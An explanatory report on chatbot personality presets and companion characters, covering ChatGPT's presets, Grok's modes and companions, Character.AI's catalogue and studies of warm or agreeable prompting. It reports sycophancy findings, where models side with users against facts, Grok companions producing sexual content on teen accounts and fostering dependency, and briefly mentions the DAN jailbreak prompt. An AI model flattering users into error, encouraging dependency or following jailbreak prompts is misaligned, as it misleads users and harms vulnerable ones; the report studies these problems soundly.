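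OpenAI has clearly chosen to leave out a preset that insults the user, since it describes Cynical as having "an irreverent tone that is not hostile". In the slider study, the chatbot could insult users at the lowest Decency setting, and a few participants found it rude or unpleasant even though they controlled the sliders.

A flatterer is very probably another deliberate omission. OpenAI presented reduced sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as an improvement in GPT-5, so it is unlikely to offer a sycophantic preset. Plenty of people might choose one, since Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which users rated overly agreeable chatbots higher and trusted them more than ordinary ones. Adding a flatterer would therefore make the menu cover more of what users want, but a company can have good reasons not to.

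Concerns about users' ages and the company's brand also keep some characters off preset lists, such as romantic and adult characters, which some companion apps and Grok offer, and characters based on famous figures. Character.ai lets people talk to William Shakespeare or Percy Jackson, but a company that sells one assistant to schools, offices and families has commercial reasons to limit its presets to personality adjectives.

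There is no obvious safety or age-related reason to leave out the courteous opponent, the character that asks first, the one that begins with its doubts, or the warm but formal neighbor. Their omission looks accidental, but OpenAI may have tried some of them and found that users disliked them, or considered them and decided they weren't worth the work. Each preset needs writing, testing and sometimes training, and the goblins that came with Nerdy show that even a harmless character can have side effects.

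Some groups may also have had little influence on the list. Ghosh and colleagues mention a study of healthcare chatbots in which certain demographic groups liked the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again, when it acted as a peer instead of an expert. A company that tested characters only on its average user would miss such a difference, even if it didn't mean to exclude anyone.

### The protest over GPT-4o

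The best-known complaint about a missing chatbot character was about a model, GPT-4o, rather than a preset. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after protests in August 2025, then retired it in February 2026 despite new protests. Many who objected missed its warmth.

For the protesters, the menu evidently didn't come close to GPT-4o, even though it included Listener in August 2025 and, by February 2026, let users select Friendly and set both warmth and enthusiasm to More. If a character were only a position on a few traits, those settings should have come close.

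Presets may have failed to replace GPT-4o because an instruction can't recreate another model's habits. Telling GPT-5.2 to be warm changes what it writes, but GPT-4o's rhythm, jokes and choice of what to notice came from its own training. If so, the menu had a gap that no additional preset could have filled. GPT-4o's unusually vocal users may also have missed the people-pleasing that OpenAI was trying to reduce, in which case OpenAI left GPT-4o's personality out deliberately.

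Other explanations for why users preferred GPT-4o have little to do with the menu. Someone who had confided in GPT-4o for a year might have rejected even a perfect copy because it wasn't the one she knew. Some users preferred GPT-4o's work on a particular task, such as fiction. Others may never have found the Listener preset because they didn't open the settings.

OpenAI could separate some of these reasons with a blind comparison. It would show people pairs of replies to their own questions, one from GPT-4o and one from a current model with Friendly selected and warmth turned up, without saying which was which. If people who had never used GPT-4o also preferred its replies, the menu was missing a character with wide appeal. If only its former users did, familiarity would be the likelier explanation. If even they had no preference, they probably objected to losing GPT-4o itself, and a better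 imitation wouldn't have satisfied them.

The protest is also a poor guide to how much this omission matters compared with others. Former GPT-4o users could describe exactly what they were missing because they had used it. People who would have liked a chatbot that asks questions first have never used one, so they could far outnumber the former GPT-4o users and still not complain to OpenAI.

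## Grok's modes and the characters of companion apps

Companion apps are designed to encourage the kind of attachment that some users formed with GPT-4o, so leaving one of their characters can be a greater loss to the user than changing a setting.

xAI's Grok shows the difference well because the same app has offered styles, roles and companion characters. A style is the same assistant in another tone. Someone who switches ChatGPT from Friendly to Efficient can carry on with the same tax question. A role also gives the chatbot a job or a set of views, as Grok's Storyteller, Unlicensed Therapist and Conspiracy voice modes do. A companion character has a name, a look, and usually a gender and an age. Grok's best-known companion, Ani, is an animated blond woman in the style of Japanese anime, with a stated age of 22.

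Modes and companion characters overlap. Grok's red panda companion, Rudi, mainly tells stories, and users can switch him to Bad Rudi, who looks the same but swears. Romantic mode offers a relationship without a specific character.

A ChatGPT user can leave Quirky for a week and return without losing anything. With a companion, she builds up a shared history, and Grok adds a relationship level that rises as she spends time with the character. Suppose she would like Mika, another Grok companion, slightly better than Ani. If she were choosing between them on the first evening, she would pick Mika. But if she starts with Ani, switching to Mika three months later means starting over with a new character, and a slight preference may not be worth that, even if her taste hasn't changed. The order in which an app introduces its companions could therefore matter for longer than the order of ChatGPT's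 presets, although no company seems to have published an experiment on this.

### From Fun mode to Ani

The first version of Grok, which xAI released in late 2023, had a Regular mode and a Fun mode. Fun mode was the same assistant with more jokes and sarcasm, and xAI dropped it about a year later. The table lists these two modes and the options that reporters and reviewers have named since then.

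| Date | Options |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Regular, Fun |
| February 2025 (voice modes) | Storyteller, Romantic, Meditation, Conspiracy, Unlicensed Therapist, Grok Doc, Professor, Sexy, Unhinged |
| July 2025 (companions) | Ani, Rudi (with Bad Rudi as a second personality) |
| February 2026 (companions) | Ani, Mika, Valentine, Rudi, Bad Rudi |

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition*, all of Grok's voice modes in early 2025, including Professor and Unhinged, used the same voice. Subscribers could also create custom characters.

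Several of these modes are characters that OpenAI leaves off its menu. TechRadar's *Grok 3's voice mode is unhinged, and that's the point* describes how Riley Goodside, an AI developer, kept interrupting the Unhinged mode and asking it to yell louder. It screamed for about 30 seconds, insulted him and ended the call. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, reports in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that Grok also had an argumentative mode by January 2026. That mode may be the closest match for the persistent opponent missing from ChatGPT's list, though there is no evidence that it is courteous.

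The companions arrived in July 2025. Engadget reported that they were for paying subscribers (*Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'*), but a Tom's Guide reviewer found them free in the iPhone app (*I tried Grok’s new companion feature*). Elon Musk announced a male companion called Valentine within days of the launch, according to Euronews (2025).

The Tom's Guide reviewer's conversation with Ani shows how a companion differs from a Romantic mode. Ani had a moving body, a black dress and background jazz, and called him "my favorite person" in its opening line. When he came back after a break, it told him how slowly time had passed without him. Grok's general abilities were still available, but he had to keep ignoring the flirting before Ani gave him advice about buying $5,000 clown shoes and ranked the Teletubbies.

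Mika came later. Tech Dev Notes, a site that catalogues Grok's features, gives her age as 24 and calls her a loyal friend with a wild heart. A review blog's *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026) counted five characters in February 2026 and said users couldn't create their own. Coursera's *What is Grok*, an undated guide that was online in July 2026, names only Ani, Rudi and Valentine. xAI doesn't seem to publish dated release notes as OpenAI does, so the exact list in late 2026 is uncertain.

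Grok has five companion characters, about as many as ChatGPT had presets in August 2025, but they leave bigger gaps. Good Rudi and Bad Rudi share a body. The other three are two young women and a British man, so a user who wants a middle-aged friend or a talkative aunt has no close match. A control like ChatGPT's warmth setting wouldn't help a user who likes Mika's temperament but wants a man, because each personality comes with a set gender, face and voice.

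### Prompts and features that keep people talking

In 2025 Grok's website exposed the hidden instructions for several of its characters, including Ani, the doctor and the therapist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes the instructions for a conspiracy theorist character, which were to speak in a wild voice, be suspicious of everything, and have wild theories about any subject and sincerely believe them. They also described the character's habits, such as spending a lot of time on the forum 4chan and watching videos from Infowars, a conspiracy-theory broadcaster.

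ChatGPT's Nerdy prompt was mostly about manner and enthusiasms. The conspiracy prompt also covered beliefs, which is the clearest sign that this option is a role and not a style. A user can guess that from the name, but she is less likely to guess that the prompt also included this instruction: "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." The instruction gives the character a second purpose, to prolong the conversation, though follow-up questions are a normal part of conversation and a user may welcome them.

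Holding users' attention may have been a wider aim at xAI. The Russian site vc.ru summarized a Washington Post investigation in *Возможность создания сексуализированного контента в Grok была частью стратегии*. According to that summary, xAI set Ani up to use emotional and sexual incentives to retain users, and Musk repeatedly proposed a metric for how long people spent talking to Grok. These claims come from unnamed sources, and this report relies on vc.ru's summary of them.

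The features Common Sense Media found in the app are firmer evidence. Talking to a companion and doing things it "likes" raised the relationship level. Users who kept up a "streak" of regular use unlocked clothing for the character. The app also sent notifications inviting people to resume conversations, including romantic and sexual ones. A user who switches companions presumably loses the level and the clothing, so these features discourage switching for reasons unrelated to how well the character suits her. The blog reviewer, who spent 12 days with Ani and Mika, thought the affection system was creative but the conversations were shallow.

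It is unclear how many people choose these characters. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now* cited an estimate by two former xAI employees that well over half of Grok's traffic was adult content. The estimate combines roleplay chats with images and videos, which Grok was producing by the billion, so it is weak evidence of how popular Ani or the Sexy mode is.

### A menu that depends on a birth date

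Common Sense Media tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. In the iPhone app, the testers gave true ages on some accounts and false ages on others. They used free and paid plans, and tried text, voice, images, video and companions, with the app's Kids Mode on and off. They didn't use sophisticated tricks to get around the safeguards.

Users who said they were under 18 saw a much shorter menu. It had default chat, two voice modes called Kids Story Time and Kids Trivia Game, and one companion, Good Rudi. A teenager who entered an adult birth date got the full menu. The website didn't ask for an age.

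xAI gave teenagers a shorter menu without the adult companions, but this didn't reliably keep those characters away. In long conversations on teenage accounts, Good Rudi began answering in the adult companions' voices and produced sexual content. The number of options on a menu is therefore a poor guide to what a user may encounter in a long conversation.

The testers also found companions claiming to understand the user better than the user's real friends did. When test accounts described self-harm or trouble at home, companions often offered more company instead of directing the user to an adult or a crisis line. Common Sense Media rated the product's risk unacceptable and concluded that the companion features are designed to create dependency.

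The assessment is good evidence that these failures could happen on ordinary accounts. It gives examples rather than failure rates, and testers who are looking for problems will find more of them than a typical teenager would. It describes Grok as of mid-January 2026. Testing whether streaks and relationship levels make people dependent would require a separate study that follows users over time.

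### Replika's relationships and Character.AI's catalogue

Grok's users pick from a handful of finished characters, while Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, gives each user a single companion to shape. Users choose the companion's name, gender and appearance, but the menu is mainly a list of relationship types, such as friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Types other than friend have generally required a subscription. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Replika had more than ten million registered users by 2023, and that about 40% described their companion as a romantic partner or spouse.

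On Character.AI, users create characters and publish them for others. Xingye, an app from the Chinese company MiniMax, works similarly. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) notes that Character.AI has had premade characters too. A user can find a character on the home page, through search, on its creator's page or through a link from a friend.

A Character.AI creator has to supply only a name and a greeting, which is the character's opening message. The greeting often sets a scene and gives the user a part in it, so a user who picks a boss character may start the chat as the boss's assistant. ChatGPT's Cynical personality doesn't give the user a role.

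Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected 5,761,412 Character.AI characters from 337,863 creators between April and August 2025. That is far more choice than ChatGPT's list offers, but more options alone would not fix everything wrong with that list.

The characters are less varied than their number suggests, though. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) found that only 33% of characters in its sample had a long description and 4% had a definition, the field that gives creators the most room to write. For the rest, the same language model generates a personality from a name, a greeting and perhaps a short tagline, so two brooding princes by different creators may talk almost identically.

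### How millions of characters become a short menu

No user browses all five million characters. If she looks at 50 before starting a chat (an invented but generous number), she is choosing from those 50, and whoever decides which characters appear on the home page has chosen most of them. Search helps only if she already knows what to type, and people tend not to think of options they haven't been shown.

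Users interact with the characters in the catalogue unevenly. Kieserman and colleagues counted each character's interactions, meaning the total messages exchanged with it across all users. The median was 733 for the whole collection and about 28.8 million for the 1,468 most popular characters in English.

Going by those medians, the top half of the popular group, 734 characters, had at least 28.8 million interactions each, or at least 21 billion in total. The less popular half of the whole collection, about 2.9 million characters, had at most 733 each, or at most about 2.1 billion in total. The first group therefore had at least about ten times as many interactions as the second. The true gap is probably wider, because the collection missed some very popular characters, such as imitations of Elon Musk.

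This concentration could have arisen without steering. The most popular character the paper quotes, a teacher from a Japanese manga series, had about 842 million interactions, and many of its users were presumably already fans. Interactions also accumulate over time, which favors older characters, and a few devoted users can send thousands of messages each.

An experiment with music suggests that seeing how popular something is can itself influence what people choose. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported how 14,341 people chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the songs, while others belonged to one of eight separate groups and saw how often people in their own group had downloaded each song. The counts made the popular songs more popular, especially when the researchers ranked the list by downloads, and different songs became popular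 in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere.

Character.AI shows the number of interactions on a character's page, so something similar may happen there. A few characters would probably be popular under any ranking, but others may have millions of messages because they spent an early week on the home page. Character.AI could test this by showing the same characters to different users in different orders, but it doesn't seem to have published such a test.

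The home page may also be a poor guide to what matters to users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's discussions of Character.AI on Discord, found that they rarely mentioned some kinds of character that were popular on the home page, such as those based on memes. People may click on such a character once and forget it, or they may use it often but find nothing to discuss.

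### Which characters people make and use

Kieserman and colleagues compared the 1,468 popular characters, which show what users talk to, with a random sample of 1,000 from the collection, which mostly shows what creators write. The gender percentages in the table cover only characters whose gender was stated, and some "characters" are groups that include both men and women.

| | Most popular | Random sample |
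|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Relationship unclear | 32% | 43% |
| Clearly not intimate | 5% | 6% |
| Built around a difference in power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Includes a man | 87% | 79% |
| Includes a woman | 17% | 24% |

The intimacy in these character descriptions ranges from a marriage to a secret crush. The researchers classified the descriptions by hand, with good agreement, and used a language model to extract details such as gender after checking it against human judgments on 149 characters. They studied only what creators wrote, not how the characters behaved in conversation.

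Jealous, powerful and violent characters are all more common in the popular group, and about 8% of the popular characters belong to the mafia or other organized crime. The simplest explanation is that users like such characters, since similar men are common in romantic fiction. But if Character.AI's home page favored them early on, their lead would partly reflect that placement. The table doesn't show how much of the lead comes from each.

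The most-used characters on Character.AI are predominantly men, whereas xAI launched Grok's companions with a flirtatious woman and a panda and added a man later. That launch menu would have been a poor match for what Character.AI's users choose. But the two services may attract different people, and xAI may have known what its customers wanted.

Gender and power also shape the user's role. Lee and Joseph analyzed about 2.1 million English greetings collected between July 2024 and January 2025. The greetings often portrayed the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other people in the scene. Using a deliberately cautious count, they also linked roughly one character in four to an existing fictional world or a real celebrity. Their sample began with creators featured on the home page and spread through the accounts those creators followed, so it isn't a random sample of the site.

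A user who wants to play the chief executive rather than the assistant would therefore have to look harder. The millions of characters very likely include one that suits her, so coverage is good in principle. But if she never sees that character and accepts the assistant's part because most of the characters on her screen offer it, the display has steered her choice.

Many of the characters aren't companions in the usual sense. The Discord study describes a Narrator, which runs a whole scene, such as a summer camp with several inhabitants, and a Proxy, which stands in for somebody the user knows, such as an annoying sister, so that the user can act out a quarrel. Kieserman and colleagues analyzed Reddit posts in which one person talked to parent-like characters to feel better and another replayed situations that had once triggered mental health crises. Grok's Storyteller comes close to a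 Narrator. No published list from Grok or ChatGPT has anything like a Proxy, and a company could hardly write one in advance because it doesn't know the person being imitated.

### Ready-made partners and self-made ones

People who write their own companions don't have to choose from a preset list, at least in principle. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with chatbots, recording more than 62 hours of conversation. They recruited from a Chinese-language online community whose members swap guides to writing prompts, compare their partners' personality settings and help one another when an update changes how a partner talks.

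Even there, people seldom create a character from scratch. The community grew after a creator known as Lisa posted about her relationship with DAN, and the posts drew more than ten million views. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", began as a prompt that users shared to get ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. It was in effect a ready-made character, though no company offered it on a menu. A newcomer who copies a popular guide is also choosing from a list written by other users.

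Pang and colleagues conclude that users help create the sense that the relationship is real, and that the chatbot tends to amplify whatever emotional state they bring to it. This fits the idea that people grow more attached to a partner they have shaped themselves. Research on other products also supports this idea. In 2012 Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely reported that people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, compared with 48 cents among people who got one already assembled.

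Unlike a box, however, a companion character talks back. Interviews with people already in such relationships also can't show that writing the partner caused the attachment, because people who care more may put more work into the writing. Users can become devoted to ready-made characters too, and Grok's relationship levels are an attempt to produce that devotion without having users write the character.

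A fair test would pair each person who writes a companion and uses it for a month with someone who uses the same companion without having written it. If the writers become more attached, the cause could be the writing or the better fit, since each writer described what she wanted. Adding a third person, who writes a companion but is randomly assigned the first person's, would help separate the two causes, because she would have done the writing without getting the fit.

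### Characters that companies and laws remove

Users have to find another preset when a company withdraws one, but a companion character that the company changes may keep its name and face while no longer behaving as it did. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay without warning. Pang and colleagues recount that users compared their grief to losing a human partner, and that moderators of Replika's Reddit forum pinned suicide hotline numbers. The company later restored the feature for existing users. The menu of relationships looked the same throughout, so a record of its options would not have shown the most important change.

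Age limits restrict the choice of characters further. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after lawsuits over the deaths of teenage users. Teenagers could still use one Grok companion, but they could no longer chat freely with any of Character.AI's millions of characters. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports from court documents that, of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million belonged to people who had given an age under 18.

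Copyright also limits which characters an app can offer. After Disney sent Character.AI a legal demand in 2025, the company took down characters from Disney cartoons, Star Wars and Marvel. At least a quarter of the characters that Lee and Joseph studied were based on fictional worlds or real celebrities, so a few more such demands could remove a large part of the catalogue, even if no one judged those characters harmful. The roles that characters play also carry legal risks. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, Pennsylvania sued in May 2026 after one of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

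Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In December, it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the bidding for its platform. The buyer is to keep the service running and take over adult users' chat histories so that they can keep their characters. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reports that accounts of users under 18 won't transfer, and that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the sale over fears about private data. A Delaware court set hearings on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

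Users have been able to export their data, but an exported chat only records what the character wrote. Someone who pasted it into another chatbot to recreate the character would have the same difficulty as the people who tried to recreate GPT-4o with a warmer preset.

In China, new rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. An earlier draft, which the country's internet regulator published in December 2025, would have required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion, and would have banned services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The ban was presumably meant to protect elderly users from fraud or confusion, but some of them, such as lonely widowers, might want a companion that imitates a relative.

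The rules also affected characters that users had made. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that two of China's largest technology companies were withdrawing the option to create such characters. Previously, an adult who liked none of a company's presets could write her own character. If a service keeps its presets but disables custom characters, its official menu is no shorter, but she loses the only option that suited her.

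## Whether choosing a tone changes more than tone

The hidden instructions for Grok's conspiracy theorist specified the character's beliefs as well as its manner, and a user who picks that character presumably expects this. OpenAI, by contrast, promises that ChatGPT's presets change its style but not its capabilities or safety rules.

That promise could mean three things. It could mean that the facts stay the same, so that ChatGPT gives the same boiling point for water under every preset. It could mean that judgments and advice stay the same, so that ChatGPT doesn't call a business plan reckless under Cynical and promising under Friendly. Or it could mean that ChatGPT disagrees as readily under every preset, for example by correcting a user who insists on a wrong date. A chatbot could have the same knowledge under two presets and still give in to the user more easily under one of them.

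A user can't tell from ChatGPT's menu whether a preset changes only the wording of replies or also how often ChatGPT corrects her. If only the wording changes, she can pick whichever preset she enjoys most. But if ChatGPT also corrects her less often under Friendly, she would want to know that before asking about her medication.

OpenAI's sample replies suggest that the facts mostly stay the same across personalities. Asked whether ants farm fungi, ChatGPT answers yes under all seven options, but under Quirky it adds that ants were already doing this while dinosaurs were still around. That addition is probably wrong, because in 2024 Ted Schultz and colleagues dated the origin of ant farming to about 66 million years ago, around the time an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs. One example can't show that Quirky makes ChatGPT less accurate, but an instruction to be imaginative does encourage a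 model to add claims that a plain answer would leave out.

Advice varies more from preset to preset. To a user facing a big presentation, ChatGPT under Efficient recommends choosing one core message and repeating it in the opening, body and closing, while under Professional it recommends inhaling for four seconds and exhaling for six, three times. However, two replies under the same preset might differ as much.

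### Training models to be warmer

The best-known experiments on this question concern warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, cite OpenAI's help page as an example of the assumption that a model's style can change without affecting anything else. They tested this assumption on GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

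The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on example replies. The examples came from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 replies, all of which GPT-4o rewrote to sound warmer. Its instructions, which the preprint reproduces, were to show empathy, offer reassurance and sound like a trusted friend, while preserving every factual detail and avoiding emoji and most greetings. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals to check that they kept the content.

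The researchers then put the same questions to each original model and its warm version. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and all had answers that could be marked right or wrong. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors on all four tasks, with increases from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine.

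The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong answer that the user believed. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for, or deference to, the chatbot | 5.2 |
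| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong answer the user believed | 11.0 |
| The question, an emotion and a wrong answer | 12.1 |

Agreeing with the user can't explain the first row, because those users hadn't stated a belief, and most of the gap was already there. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary of the same title (2026), most models answer that stopping a heart attack by coughing is a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it is fascinating how coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

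The averages in the table are smaller than the figures in most reports of the study. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describe the models and conditions with the largest losses. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in their press release that warmer chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", which conflates percentage points with percent.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth caused the gap between the warm models and the originals. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

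The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. If fine-tuning itself had caused the increase in errors, the cold models should have shown a similar increase.

Most of the warm models kept their scores on the standard tests, so in that narrow sense OpenAI's promise of unchanged capabilities could be true of them. But the warm models were less accurate when they answered in free text, which is how people use a chatbot.

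### Warmth or retraining

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth is to blame. They built a larger training set than the earlier study's, with 15,870 conversations from the same source. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of ChatGPT's replies and another on the originals.

On the tests of trivia, misconceptions and medicine that both studies used, accuracy across three models fell by an average of 5.9 points in the warm versions and 6.3 points in the versions with the original tone. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not to warmth.

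Both studies may be right, because they used different models. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models with about 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on only the three largest of their five models, which excluded the small Llama that had also lost general knowledge. Small models may lose accuracy from almost any fine-tuning, while larger ones lose it mainly from warm fine-tuning. The training data also differed, since one set was nearly ten times as large as the other and a cold rewrite isn't the same as an original reply.

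Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. With warm replies throughout, the average loss on the three shared tests shrank to 0.6 points. A company that chooses its training examples carefully can apparently make a model warmer without making it much worse at trivia.

However, the same warm training reduced honesty under pressure in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. This test checks whether a model contradicts what it otherwise gives as true when a prompt pushes it toward a falsehood. When the researchers matched the tone to the task and reserved warmth for emotional support, all three models scored higher than they had with warmth everywhere. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest drop could be chance. Still, even this study, which defends warmth, found that warm training can make a model more likely to contradict facts it otherwise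 gets right.

### Instructions without training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine all of its replies. An instruction in the system prompt doesn't change the weights, so the earlier behavior returns when the instruction is removed. Selecting Friendly adds an instruction to a model that OpenAI has already trained, so experiments with instructions match that choice more closely than experiments with fine-tuning do.

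Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their original models the warmth instructions as a system prompt, with no further training. The models' accuracy often fell, but less than after fine-tuning and less consistently. It fell most when the user had stated a wrong answer, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama.

Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama. The table compares a minimal prompt, which asked for accuracy and banned emotional language, with the warm prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Higher scores are better.

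| Test | GPT-4o-mini, minimal → warm | Small Llama, minimal → warm |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 91.5% → 84.6% | 39.0% → 64.6% |
| Trivia | 73.2% → 62.0% | 66.4% → 69.2% |
| Common misconceptions | 82.0% → 80.9% | 74.3% → 57.9% |
| Medical exam questions | 75.6% → 73.2% | 55.0% → 42.6% |
| Honesty under pressure | 12.0% → 44.0% | 50.4% → 38.4% |
| Safe replies to risky requests | 77.1% → 84.6% | 80.6% → 81.7% |

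The same instruction made one model worse at mathematics and the other much better. Shi and colleagues suspect that the instruction's detailed wording happened to help the weaker model organize its reasoning. The trivia test also required an exact match, so GPT-4o-mini may have lost points for wording correct answers more chattily. The table suggests that a company can't assume an instruction is harmless on a new model because it was harmless on an older one, but it doesn't support a general rule about warm instructions.

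Careful wording sometimes helped. With a prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional subjects, GPT-4o-mini kept its mathematics score at 90.4% and got its best trivia score. But the prompt also told the model not to add unnecessary warmth, and the model's replies to people seeking counseling were less empathetic than under the minimal prompt.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closest to separating facts, judgments and disagreement. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with system prompts they wrote for three characters, and also without any such prompt. They told the objective character to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The mildly agreeable character was to acknowledge the user's view first and avoid direct criticism, though it could still point out mistakes. The strongly agreeable one was to side with the user even against the facts.

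| Measure | Objective | No added prompt | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on general knowledge | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Told both sides of one quarrel that they weren't in the wrong | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Correct after a user repeatedly argued for another answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

The four versions score nearly the same in the first row, which measures general knowledge, so a company that tested only that could truthfully report that all four had the same capabilities. For the second row, which measures judgment, the researchers took 1,591 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and described each one from both sides. The agreeable characters were much more likely to say that whoever was asking was not at fault. The last row measures willingness to disagree, and the strongly agreeable character gave up almost every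 correct answer.

These prompts called for agreement as well as a pleasant manner, so the last column doesn't indicate how Friendly behaves. The mildly agreeable character is a more plausible comparison, but it still ended about 15 points below the model with no added prompt. Friendly's instruction isn't public. It may contain nothing about avoiding criticism, or may explicitly require ChatGPT to correct mistakes.

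The column with no added prompt also suggests that a default may not be neutral. In a separate test, the model with no added prompt judged work more favorably when the user had said she really liked it in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With the objective character, it did so in 65.2%. Someone who wants an honest opinion of her poem might therefore do better with a well-written preset than with the default.

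Users might not enjoy talking to the objective character, though. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective character 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one. They also found it less satisfying than any other version and trusted it less than the model with no added prompt. Accuracy and ratings were measured in different tasks, so participants weren't knowingly preferring wrong answers. But a user who tries several presets and keeps the most pleasant one could easily reject the one most likely to correct their mistakes.

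Research on roles gives some support to the promise that a preset changes only tone. Wharton's *Prompting Science Report 4* (2025) concludes that telling a model it is an expert doesn't make its answers more accurate. According to the school's summary, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, telling a model it is a toddler consistently made its answers worse. The summary concludes from this that personas change style and not substance. But in its own example, a model asked to answer as a compliance officer flags different risks from one asked to answer as a sales executive, which is a difference in substance for a user who wants advice.

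Few of these experiments address the promise that safety rules stay the same. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models playing an assigned persona were at first more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models without one, and more likely to refuse harmless ones. The difference on harmful requests shrank as conversations went on. These personas were role-play characters, not style presets, and in the table above the warm instruction made GPT-4o-mini's replies safer. Even if the rules are the same under every preset, the model may apply them differently, and only testing each preset would reveal that.

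### What OpenAI has tested

OpenAI has reported one test of its presets. When it launched the first four, it said they all "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy". This is relevant because sycophancy tests concern willingness to disagree, where Naveed and Fain found the largest differences.

The statement doesn't give the passing threshold or each preset's score. The same announcement says that GPT-5 reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to elicit them, but it doesn't separate the results by preset. If the threshold was 6%, presets scoring 1% and 5.9% would both have passed, even though the second was sycophantic almost six times as often. The statement also covers only the four original presets on GPT-5, not later presets or models.

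No outside researcher seems to have published a test of ChatGPT's own presets. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends that tests of any persona change also measure factual accuracy and how often the model affirms false beliefs. For ChatGPT, that would mean asking the same questions under all seven options on the same model, first on their own and then with the user stating a wrong answer they believe. In a final round, the user would object to correct answers. The results for each option would be compared with those for Default.

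With those results, OpenAI could replace its general promise with a description users can act on, such as "Friendly: gentler wording, corrects you as often as Default". It could also publish the rules that apply to every style. *PersonaFactory* (2026) includes rules of this kind in a prompt for varying a model's style. They tell the model to keep every fact, step and number the answer needs, never invent facts to fit the style, and put correctness and safety before style. These general rules don't mention disagreement, and a model may not follow them, but if such rules were published, users and researchers could check the model's behavior against them.

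### How Nerdy's goblins spread

All the experiments on instructions rest on the assumption that a preset affects only the people who select it. The history of the Nerdy preset suggests that this assumption can fail when a company also trains its model for the preset. The evidence comes from an account OpenAI published on 29 April 2026.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

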